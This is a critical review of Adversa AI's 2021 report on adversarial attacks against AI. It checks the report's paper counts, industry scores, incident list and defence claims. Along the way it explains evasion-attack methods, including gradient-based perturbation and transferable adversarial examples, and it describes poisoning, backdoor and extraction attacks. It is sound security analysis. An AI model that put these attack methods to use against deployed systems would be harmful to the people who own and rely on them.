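# Adversa AI's 2021 report "The Road to Secure and Trusted AI"

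## What the report is and the field it surveyed

Adversa AI's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI* is a 26-page report on ten years of research into attacks on artificial intelligence systems. The company, an Israeli start-up that sells AI security assessments and advice, published it on 21 April 2021. Its authors are Alex Polyakov, the chief executive, and Eugene Neelou, the chief technology officer. They describe themselves as the company's founders in a comment they sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later that year (Neelou and Polyakov, 2021). Both came from conventional computer security. Their slides for a 2021 security conference, *The History of Adversarial AI*, list 13 years in that field for Neelou, 18 for Polyakov, and six years in AI for each.

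Polyakov and Neelou wrote for company managers more than for researchers. In its launch-day press release, *Adversa releases Secure and Trusted AI report with exclusive retrospective, trends, predictions*, the company said the report was for "anyone responsible for AI risk and security". On the closing page, Polyakov and Neelou complain that many of the business people who would have to pay for protection do not know about the problem.

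The report's nine-point executive summary ends with its main conclusion, that the "AI industry is terrifyingly unprepared for real-world attacks against AI systems." Adversa AI repeats this in the closing words, on the grounds that traditional security products do not work for AI and nobody has yet developed reliable products that do. This conclusion is about missing defences, and the summary covers the frequency of attacks separately, under the heading "Skyrocketing AI incidents". The quoted wording comes from version 1.1, whose full text survives. The first edition may have been worded differently, since the press release has "woefully unprepared" at the same point.

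### How an evasion attack works

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples. To train an image classifier, for instance, developers give it a large set of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, manipulate the inputs that the finished model receives, or use its outputs to learn things its owner wants to keep private.

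Most of the research concerns evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave what became the standard demonstration. They altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, and tried to make it label them all as ostriches.

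To a computer a photograph is a long list of numbers, in this case between 0 and 1. Call the list $x$ and a list of changes to it $r$. The researchers wanted the smallest $r$ for which the network labels $x + r$ an ostrich, while every number stays between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they approximated it. An optimisation procedure adjusted the pixels to make this quantity as small as possible:

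$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x + r, \text{ostrich})$$

The first term grows with the size of the change, and the loss shrinks as the network's prediction moves towards "ostrich". $c$ sets the balance between the two, and the researchers searched for a value that flipped the label.

Szegedy and colleagues' method worked on every picture they tried, on every network they studied. Over 64 of the AlexNet examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so a person would struggle to tell the altered picture from the original. Random noise does much less harm. When they added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

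Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the shifts push the total in the same direction. The total then moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a small colour photograph with 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the total moves by 10.5, although no single input moves by even one per cent of its range. Random noise pushes the total up about as often as down, so it mostly cancels out.

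Deep networks are not simple sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like sums for the same trick to work. Their recipe takes a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ measures the error of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the error, and $\eta$ is the resulting change. An $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the answer of another classifier, GoogLeNet. On handwritten digits, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

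Both methods as described need access to the model's internals, which an outsider usually lacks. But adversarial examples often carry over between models. When Szegedy and colleagues took digits altered to fool one classifier and fed them to others, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, prepare images against it, and try them on the real target, though success is quite uncertain. AlexNet is a convolutional network, and theorists were still publishing on this weakness in such networks in February 2026, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

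### Other attacks, and how they differ from software flaws

Four further attacks recur in the literature, and the definitions have since settled. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy that NIST publishes, describe them much as Polyakov and Neelou did in 2021:

- In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the data a model learns from, so that the model later misbehaves.
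- In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and the model behaves normally until an input contains it.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model and uses the answers to work out its internal details.
- In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record, say one patient's file, was part of the training data.

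Adversa AI sorts all such attacks into three classes. Manipulation misleads a model, infection corrupts the model or its data, and exfiltration steals information from it.

An engineer can usually find and patch an ordinary software flaw, such as a missing check on input length or an insecure setting. AlexNet's errors on the ostrich photographs involved no such mistake. Its code ran as intended, and the errors came from the same learned weights that produce the right answers on other pictures. Polyakov and Neelou stress that conventional programs take commands a developer can filter, whereas an AI system may take its "commands" from images, speech or its surroundings, where malicious input is harder to recognise. In their slides, they trace the difference to how the systems are built, with fixed program logic in conventional software and flexible training in AI.

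Defence differs too. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning algorithms, so developers adopt defences that seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

The difference between AI and other software can be overstated. Writing for the US cybersecurity agency CISA in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Lai and Spring insist that "AI is a type of software system" and that its makers owe customers the same care as any other software maker. Adversa AI is not quite consistent on this point. The report's closing page cites "fundamental differences" to explain why traditional products fail, but beside the list of top attacks, Polyakov and Neelou remark that most attacks on AI resemble traditional attacks on applications.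 Both claims can be partly true, since an attacker's aims and a company's security routines may carry over from older software even where the repair does not. But someone who reads only the closing page will think that existing security practice has little to offer, which does not follow from the attacks themselves.

### From spam filters to a thousand papers a year

Polyakov and Neelou trace the ideas behind the field to the early 1990s and date its revival to 2004. Many later papers instead treat the subject as a discovery about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this the field's "primary misconception". It dates the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, studied how to get past spam filters. Those filters were linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence, like the sum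 in Goodfellow's explanation. A spammer could bring the total below the spam threshold by misspelling a few incriminating words or adding some innocent ones, while keeping the message readable.

Other work followed well before anyone fooled AlexNet. According to Biggio and Roli, Barreno and colleagues had distinguished attacks on training from attacks on a finished model by 2006, and the machine learning conference NIPS held a workshop on the subject in 2007. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues brought the subject to a much larger audience because deep networks were then becoming the standard tool for recognising images. Adversa AI calls this paper the first academic paper to describe adversarial attacks on deep learning, and dates the field's fast growth from 2014.

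The company's figures show growth starting a little later. It counted five papers each for 2013 and 2014 on arXiv, a public repository where researchers post their work, then 20 in 2015, 56 in 2016, 218 in 2017, 617 in 2018 and 1,002 in 2019, for a ten-year total of 1,932. The low early counts reflect where people posted papers as much as what they were studying, given the workshops and journal issues that Biggio and Roli list from that period. The later growth is clear and has continued. Vassilev and colleagues reported more than 11,354 references on arXiv from 2021 to July 2024.

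### What the 26 pages contain

The report opens with a short introduction on why AI needs security, then covers the parts below in order. The right-hand column gives the basis for each part, mostly from the two methodology pages at the end.

| Pages | Part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | Quotations from ten experts | Comments the company requested or received from readers |
| 7 | Executive summary | No entry in the methodology |
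| 8 | Past, present and future of AI security | Open sources; the team's choice of highlights and its own forecasts |
| 9 | Six incidents | Open sources; the team's choice |
| 10–13 | Papers by area of AI, type of data, application and industry | Counting, plus one score from "expert matching" |
| 14 | Papers per year | Counting |
| 15 | Milestones | The team's choice |
| 16 | Government initiatives | Public documents; the team's choice of the most significant |
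| 17–19 | Papers by country and by purpose; attacks by class | Counting |
| 20 | Top ten attacks | Counting |
| 21 | A recommended security lifecycle | Adaptation of frameworks from NIST and the advisory firm Gartner |

The experts come first, and they are a varied group. They include Battista Biggio, co-author of *Wild Patterns* and co-founder of the security company Pluribus One; Vered Shwartz, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI; and Ariel Herbert-Voss, then at OpenAI. The layout does not link the quotations to names, but the company's website attributes some of them. Biggio warned that AI "may become the weakest link in the security chain", a phrase that Biggio and Roli had already used in 2017. Herbert-Voss compared protecting AI with investing in security for the rest of a company's technology. Ottenheimer, a technologist who works on digital ethics, said that the first step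 is always awareness. Rochford, whom the expert page introduces as a researcher and former Gartner analyst, said that "we can't bolt security on this time". Adversa AI's press release also calls Rochford an "Adversa Advisor", so at least one of the ten experts had a connection to the company.

Some of the report's advice discourages alarm. One quoted expert tells companies to fund work that fits "a realistic threat model", a considered view of who might attack a given system and what they would want from it, because not all AI systems are equal targets. Another advises them to avoid products that rely on "FUD marketing" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and to begin by making training data traceable. Adversa AI deserves credit for including this advice, which appears a page before the words "terrifyingly unprepared".

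The incidents on page 9 range from the exposure of Netflix customers' viewing histories to fatal crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot. Adversa AI attributes the selection to the "expert opinions of our team" and uses the same phrase for the forecasts on page 8, including an AI security market worth $2–6 billion by 2025. It bases the milestones on "our expert opinion". It admits that it may have missed some government initiatives.

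The "top ten attacks" are ranked by how often they appear in research papers, so evasion leads because researchers study it most, and the ranking doesn't measure damage. The industry page gives two percentages. Attack Research is the share of research attacks that concern a given industry, while Transferable Risk is Polyakov and Neelou's judgement of which attacks would carry over from other industries. They don't explain in the methodology pages how they made that judgement, or how they got from any of the counts to the conclusion that the industry is unprepared.

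## How the 1,932 papers were counted and sorted

The methodology pages give enough detail to follow what Polyakov and Neelou did, but not enough to repeat it.

### Which papers they included

Adversa AI took its papers from arXiv alone. The company wanted to track interest in the subject rather than evaluate peer-reviewed work, and it considered arXiv the biggest open collection of unreviewed research. It used other sources, which it doesn't name, only for "cross-validation and enrichment".

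Counting only arXiv papers can miss a fair amount of the literature. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) surveys more than 80 papers on one kind of attack, of which more than 65% were on arXiv. If that share is typical, the corpus is missing up to a third of the literature, though such a small, narrow survey is weak evidence. Adversa AI expects that it undercounts papers from China, because of language differences and a "siloed research environment".

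Adversa AI counts each paper in the year it was first submitted to arXiv, even if a journal had published it earlier. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of attacks on models that work with tables of data, also dates papers by their first preprint, because that better reflects when the work became public. This reasoning fails for a paper that appeared in a journal in 2012 and reached arXiv in 2017, which Adversa AI counts in 2017. Such papers lower the already low early counts and make the later rise look steeper.

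Papers also had to concern deliberate attacks. Polyakov and Neelou left out work that uses adversarial examples to explain a model's decisions, work on general robustness, and work on controlling superintelligent AI. They also left out papers on fairness, accountability and transparency unless those covered attacks or defences. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues draw nearly the same boundary in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, a review commissioned by the British government. The boundary is sensible but hard to apply. Training a model on adversarial examples can protect it from an attacker or just make it more reliable, and the experiments may look identical, so whether such a paper is included can depend on how its authors introduce it. This could matter quite a lot, because nearly half the corpus consists of defence papers.

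Adversa AI calls the result "what we believe is a complete list". Outsiders can't check this because the company published neither its search terms nor the list. It also doesn't say how many people sorted the papers, or how often two of them would have given a paper the same label. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues, by contrast, list 30 search terms, name their databases, and describe how they filtered about 18,000 publications down to 415.

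Evasion makes up 81.0% of the attacks and poisoning 6.8%, so no plausible amount of careless labelling would reverse their order. Differences of a few percentage points are much less reliable.

### The yearly counts

| Year | Papers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 | 4 |
| 2011 | 3 | 7 |
| 2012 | 2 | 9 |
| 2013 | 5 | 14 |
| 2014 | 5 | 19 |
| 2015 | 20 | 39 |
| 2016 | 56 | 95 |
| 2017 | 218 | 313 |
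| 2018 | 617 | 930 |
| 2019 | 1,002 | 1,932 |

The counts add up to 1,932. The last two years, 2018 and 2019, account for 1,619 of the papers (84%), so the percentages below mostly describe research from those years, even though the report's subtitle is "The Decade of AI Security Challenges".

The yearly count of papers grew 3.9-fold in 2017, 2.8-fold in 2018 and 1.6-fold in 2019. Growth was still very fast in 2019, but it was slowing. In Adversa AI's press release, Neelou describes "an exponential growth of interest" in testing AI systems, which would mean multiplying by roughly the same factor each year.

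The chart of yearly counts also shows "Over 1500" papers for 2020. This figure previews a follow-up report and is not part of the 1,932, though Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* gave it as the number for 2019. The "over 3500 papers" in the press release probably comes from adding the two counts. Since 1,932 plus 1,500 is only 3,432, the true number for 2020 would have to be slightly higher than 1,500.

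### What researchers attacked

Vision accounts for 65% of the attacks, analytics for 18%, language for 13% and autonomy for 4%. In a separate sorting by type of data, images (60.8%), 3D data (2.2%) and video (1.9%) total 64.9%, close to vision's share. Autonomy's share is small partly because Adversa AI uses the word for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, so an attack on a self-driving car's camera counts as vision.

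Polyakov and Neelou also found "over 1000 attack cases" against 58 kinds of AI application. These are attacks that researchers describe in papers, not attacks by criminals. Image classification accounts for 43.4% of the cases, followed by face recognition (6.7%), data analytics (6.4%), malware detection (4.3%) and speech recognition (3.0%).

Vision has the largest share of papers mainly because it is convenient to study. Adversa AI says that image data is easier to attack and makes for more convincing demonstrations. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues reached the same view from their own sample, and added that results on images don't carry over to other applications. Adversa AI warns readers not to assume that other systems are safer, and suggests that applications with fewer attacks "might be at greater risk" because fewer people are working on defences for them. That may well be right,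 but if both large and small shares are signs of danger, the shares can't be used to rank applications by risk.

### Attacks against defences

By purpose, 49.0% of the papers analyse attacks, 47.2% propose defences, 2.6% are surveys and 1.2% introduce tools. That is about 947 attack papers and 912 defence papers.

The four shares add up to exactly 100%, so each paper apparently got one label. But many papers cover both attack and defence, as around 11% did in the poisoning survey. If the same proportion held for the corpus, about 200 papers could have been given either label, and slightly different labelling would have put defences ahead.

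In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) collected the papers cited in 16 reviews from leading security venues and labelled each by its main contribution. Zhang put papers with no clear main contribution in a separate group and left them out of the analysis. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper, compared with 1.04 in Adversa AI's corpus. Zhang published the data, so readers who disagree with a label can change it and recount.

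The two ratios are compatible. Several of Zhang's 16 reviews cover a single kind of attack and cite far more attacks than defences. The ratio also varies by venue. Zhang found 2.10 attack papers per defence paper at security venues and 1.12 at AI venues. A corpus from arXiv, where machine learning researchers post heavily, could easily contain about as many defence papers as attack papers.

Next to the near-equal shares, Adversa AI comments that there are "dozens of effective attacks and almost no efficient defenses". The count can't support this, because the labels record a paper's topic, not whether its method works.

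Neelou and Polyakov's conference slides from May 2021 give the same split of 49% attacks, 47% defences, 3% surveys and 1% tools. But the slides refer to over 4,000 papers and over 2,000 attack cases, about twice as many as in the report. Either the proportions stayed the same to the nearest percentage point while the collection doubled, or Neelou and Polyakov reused the old percentages.

### Countries

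The United States has 47.0% and China 13.5%, with the United Kingdom and Germany tied for third at 5.3%. The arithmetic suggests that the American figure is not the share "of all research papers", although Adversa AI presents it that way in its press release.

According to Adversa AI, 23% of the papers have authors from more than one country, but the countries' shares add up to 99.7%. If these were shares of papers, with each paper counted once for every country involved, the total should be well over 100%. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of all country credits, with a paper by American and Chinese authors generating one credit for each country.

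The per-person figures also suggest that the report's headline number understates the role of American institutions. Adversa AI gives the United States 3.59 papers per million people. For a population of about 328 million, that comes to nearly 1,180 papers, so American institutions probably had a part in about 61% of the corpus. The same calculation gives about 17% for China.

### Two totals for the same attacks

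The report breaks attacks down twice, once into the three classes and once into the top ten. Each of the ten carries a class label, so a reader can add them up and compare:

| Class | Sum of the top ten | Class page |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| Infection | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Exfiltration | 8.5% | 7.8% |

Polyakov and Neelou don't explain the gap. Rarer attacks outside the top ten can't account for it, because the ten already add up to 100.0%. They may have counted attack cases for one page and papers for the other, so that a paper with two kinds of privacy attack counted twice in the top ten. Or they may have labelled some attacks differently on each page. Anti-watermarking, which defeats the hidden marks that prove who owns a model, is an odd fit for exfiltration. Moving its 0.6% to manipulation would bring exfiltration down to 7.9%, close to the figure on the class page,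 but infection would still be 0.8 points too high.

The gap is too small to change which class dominates, but it shows that the sorting wasn't precise enough to justify figures to one decimal place.

### The two industry scores

The industry page has the boldest numbers in the report. This is the full table, reordered by Attack Research:

| Industry | Attack Research | Transferable Risk |
|---|---|---|
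| Internet | 23% | 97% |
| Cybersecurity | 17% | 61% |
| Biometrics | 16% | 87% |
| Automotive | 13% | 74% |
| Healthcare | 9% | 95% |
| Industrial | 5% | 79% |
| Retail | 5% | 86% |
| Smart home | 4% | 67% |
| Finance | 4% | 89% |
| Surveillance | 3% | 41% |
| Robotics | 1% | 77% |

The PDF stores each column as a separate block of text, so matching the numbers to industries requires assuming that all three columns are in the same order. This assumption is fairly safe for Attack Research, because the top four figures match those in the press release, but there is no such outside check for Transferable Risk.

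For the Attack Research count, Polyakov and Neelou assigned each attack to an industry by the purpose of the model and its data. For example, they assigned an attack on a system that divides street scenes into parts, tested on dashboard camera pictures, to automotive.

It is less clear what total the industry percentages are shares of. The Attack Research column adds up to 100% but has no row for attacks that belong to no industry. Yet 43.4% of all attack cases concern image classification, often a general-purpose task like telling ostriches from other animals. The industry count seems to leave out many of these cases. Face recognition makes up 6.7% of attack cases, but biometrics makes up 16% of Attack Research. Medical imaging makes up 1.9%, but healthcare makes up 9%. Other applications in the same industries may explain part of the difference. If they don't, the industry percentages are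 shares of a smaller pool, and "13% automotive" does not mean 13% of the attacks in the corpus.

Transferable Risk is a percentage that Adversa AI writes "reveals the real threat landscape based on our expert matching". The idea is reasonable, because two industries that use similar models are open to similar attacks, so research on one is a warning to the other. But Adversa AI gives no formula, doesn't list which industries match, and doesn't define what the percentage is a percentage of. In their slides, Neelou and Polyakov replace "expert matching" with the more statistical-sounding "risk correlation", but they give no statistics.

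Adversa AI gives the example of face recognition, where attacks carry over between biometrics and surveillance, so attacks on either "may be counted toward" the other. One would expect the two to have similar scores, but biometrics has 87% and surveillance 41%.

The biometrics and surveillance scores could be consistent if each adds up the Attack Research shares of every industry whose attacks carry over. Both would then start from 19%, their combined share, and the remaining industries would have to add 68 points for biometrics but only 22 for surveillance. That would require a large body of attacks that threaten biometrics but not surveillance, and Polyakov and Neelou don't name any.

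The executive summary also fits the scores poorly. It names automotive, smart home devices and finance as the industries attackers will target next. Finance scores high, but automotive ranks eighth of eleven and smart home ninth. Given the two mismatches, the Transferable Risk column may well be in a different order from the industry names, which would mean that the scores in the table above belong to other industries. Correcting the order would remove the mismatches, but the scores would still lack a method, so they are not a sound basis for a company manager's decisions.

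### Did research double?

On page 8, Adversa AI predicts that the "total amount of research will double in coming years." It gives no date and doesn't say whether the running total or the yearly output will double.

The best outside record is Nicholas Carlini's (2018) online list of papers on adversarial examples. Carlini is a researcher known for breaking published defences. His list held more than 1,000 papers in November 2019. It had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to *New pages*, in which a research group at Waseda University announced an automated continuation. The continuation had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026.

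The additions are not quite comparable with Carlini's entries. The Waseda group trained a classifier on the wording of the original list, and the group now lists every new arXiv paper that the classifier rates at least 40% likely to belong. On papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a genuine entry above an outsider 99.8% of the time. But the additions include many papers on poisoning and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to break its rules. The classifier also gave a 73% rating to a paper on using machine learning to protect ordinary websites from a conventional attack. So 2,806 is a generous count of adversarial example papers, although the mix of topics is closer to the range of attacks that Adversa AI counted.

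A separate search produced a count of a similar order of magnitude. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether AI can break published defences, researchers crawled 612,495 arXiv papers spanning ten years and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples.

The forecast was therefore correct on either reading. A doubled running total would be 3,864, and the company's slides gave a higher figure a month after the report came out. A doubled yearly output would be about 2,000 papers, and the Waseda list is well above that. But the forecast was easy to meet, because the running total had more than doubled in 2019 alone, from 930 to 1,932, and with the 2020 papers it was already most of the way to doubling again when the report was published.

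From late 2019 to September 2025, Carlini's list grew by at most 2,200 papers a year on average, and the Waseda list is growing by about 2,900 a year. Adversa AI counted 1,002 papers for 2019, so yearly output has perhaps tripled in seven years, after rising eighteenfold in the three years before that. Polyakov and Neelou did not forecast this slowdown. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* shows that output in at least one subfield rose until 2021 and then held roughly steady.

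## Does the evidence show an industry unprepared for attack?

Adversa AI argues that companies are unprepared because research attacks are multiplying, incidents are increasing and working defences hardly exist. Its counts of research papers support the claim about research attacks. They don't measure how often criminals attack AI systems or what protection companies have, so the rest of the argument needs other evidence.

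### The six incidents

Adversa AI chose two incidents for each of three standard aims of computer security: confidentiality (keeping data private), integrity (keeping behaviour correct) and availability (keeping a system running).

| Incident | Aim | What happened | Did anyone manipulate a working AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix, 2006 | Confidentiality | Netflix shared rental records for research, and outsiders recovered details about subscribers | No, they worked on released data |
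| Target | Confidentiality | The retailer predicted from purchases which customers were pregnant, and sent them coupons | No, the system did what Target wanted |
| Hong Kong protests | Integrity | Protesters used masks, 3D-printed glasses and makeup to avoid police face recognition | Yes |
| Tay | Integrity | Twitter users sent abusive remarks to Microsoft's chatbot, which picked them up | Yes |
| Tesla | Availability | Cars on Autopilot crashed, one after failing to recognise a stopped van | No |
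| Cloi | Availability | LG's home robot stopped responding during a public demonstration | No |

Only the protesters and the Twitter users manipulated a working AI system. Adversa AI excluded papers without malicious intent from its corpus, and the same rule would have excluded at least the Target, Tesla and LG cases. Even the protesters are a borderline case. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop, that it is hard to tell a worrying attack from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses near a face recognition camera.

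Six hand-picked examples also can't show that incidents are "skyrocketing". The executive summary names automotive, biometrics, robotics and internet as the industries where incidents are growing. The examples include at least one from each, so the claim may be based on little more than these examples. Neelou was more cautious with Dark Reading, which reported him as saying that such attacks were "not yet numerous".

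On 27 May 2021, five weeks after the report came out, Neelou and Polyakov presented a different list at the HITB security conference. They left only the Netflix entry unchanged. The new entries include the copying of OpenAI's language model GPT-2, the evasion of Cylance's malware detector, and the poisoning of a dataset at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. The Tesla entry is now about someone fooling Autopilot, which "could lead" to a crash.

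This list fits the subject much better, because almost every entry involves a deliberate attack. But the slide is titled "Real Incidents In AI Systems", and Vassilev and colleagues classify the Cylance case as a demonstration by researchers that led to no real-world attacks. The slides also describe face recognition tests for a smart home supplier, in which glasses and bandanas fooled the systems best. Neelou and Polyakov concede there that they see "No clear understanding of real-world risks beyond research", which is hard to reconcile with "skyrocketing".

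### How real attackers behave

Fraud offers better examples. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify identities, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or showed deepfakes and pictures of other people, hoping to claim unemployment benefits. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes thieves who used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and took $77 million.

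In these cases the criminals attacked AI systems, and some of them also used AI to do it. Adversa AI doesn't distinguish between attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. The "first public incident" in its timeline is a case in which criminals used an AI-generated voice to extort money but didn't attack an AI system.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attacks of the kind researchers study. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six, though a keyword search misses reports that use other words.

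They then examined a security company's commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks that require no calculation or access to the model. They changed the styling of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20.

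Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule out more sophisticated methods in individual cases. Their sample contained only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would have missed an adversarial example good enough to make the detector confidently wrong.

Production systems also have more layers of defence than the models in most papers. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and abnormal activity before a model judges the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. Still, skilled people can beat real detectors. In a 2021 competition, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all seven detectors missed every one, and one contestant working alone did so by day 12.

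Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues found a similar gap between laboratory and field in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Department of Defense. Their attacks cut a simple image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and to 18% when the attacker had none. But they concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. An enemy would have to alter physical objects and know a lot about the system, and often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide.

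### Whether working defences exist

For evasion attacks, Adversa AI's claim that there are "almost no efficient defenses" was close to the truth, even though its paper counts can't support it. Vassilev and colleagues describe study after study in which researchers broke published defences, including one that defeated 13. They consider three approaches resilient:

- In adversarial training, developers generate adversarial examples during training and add them with the correct labels. This is expensive and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.
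- In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to an input and returns the most likely answer. Developers can prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer, but typically only for some inputs.
- In formal verification, developers prove mathematically that a network resists certain changes. The methods are costly and scale poorly to large networks.

Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building a model that both resists evasion and stays accurate remains an open problem. Building a reliable detector of adversarial examples is as hard as building a robust model.

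The claim is too sweeping for other attacks. Differential privacy, for example, adds controlled randomness that provably limits what anyone can learn about a single person's record. It reduces accuracy somewhat and doesn't fully prevent data theft, but Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have all used it, as Raff and colleagues note. Raff and colleagues suggest protecting against poisoning by attaching a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which exposes later tampering. This would not detect changes an attacker made to a picture before anyone labelled and signed it. Signatures are also an ordinary security tool, the kind Adversa AI says doesn't work for AI.

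### The four-stage lifecycle

Adversa AI proposes a "Secure AI Lifecycle" with four stages, each with three steps:

1. **Identify.** The company lists its models, datasets and suppliers, works out how someone might attack them, and audits them for weaknesses.
2. **Protect.** It teaches staff about the risks, hardens its models and makes security part of development.
3. **Detect.** It monitors live systems, blocks attacks and hires people to attempt break-ins.
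4. **Respond.** It learns to investigate incidents, prepares plans for containing them and improves its controls afterwards.

This advice is sensible, and most of it extends ordinary security work to models. Musser and colleagues also recommend managing security risks throughout an AI system's life. But two of the steps, hardening models and blocking adversarial attacks, require the kind of defences that Adversa AI says nobody has reliably built. The company also doesn't say how many businesses had taken any of the twelve steps, and one would need to know that to call an industry unprepared.

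### What companies had in place

More direct evidence had been available for 14 months in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, a Microsoft study by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020). They interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, which conflicts with the detailed results.) Five organisations had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it.

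One security analyst explained the low priority: "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box." Companies and researchers were also largely worried about different attacks. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples, although evasion makes up 81% of the attacks in Adversa AI's count.

The sample was small, excluded start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care. Organisations in these fields should be better prepared than most, so this bias probably makes the result more worrying.

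Studies from the next two years found much the same. Apruzzese and colleagues cite interviews from 2022 in which most developers didn't understand the subject well enough to secure their systems. They also cite a 2021 study in which 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models, while the rest had some protection. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) summarises a survey that found low security awareness among 83 practitioners, and 15 interviews that revealed rudimentary attacks on real-world AI systems.

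More recent evidence is limited. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This is weak evidence of a difference, because the sample was small and the p-values for work experience in the two fields were close, at 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

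In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, and write that the gap between AI adoption and security readiness "continues to widen". This is expert judgement rather than measurement, and much of the paper's emphasis is on protecting the most advanced models. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

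Most companies had probably done little to prepare, at least up to 2022. Whether that is terrifying depends on how likely attacks are and how much damage they do.

### When a robust model pays

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need robust models, and support this with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of a normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy a company gives up by choosing a robust model. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Every attack on the normal model succeeds, so its expected cost per prediction is

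$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p$$

The robust model treats attacks like any other input and errs on them at its usual rate:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the two totals are equal when $z = Ap$. Suppose the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Out of 10,000 inputs, all 100 attacks succeed and the model gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, which is 495, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model makes fewer errors only if it is more than 94.05% accurate. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, that threshold rises to 94.99%, and almost any loss of accuracy makes the robust model the worse choice.

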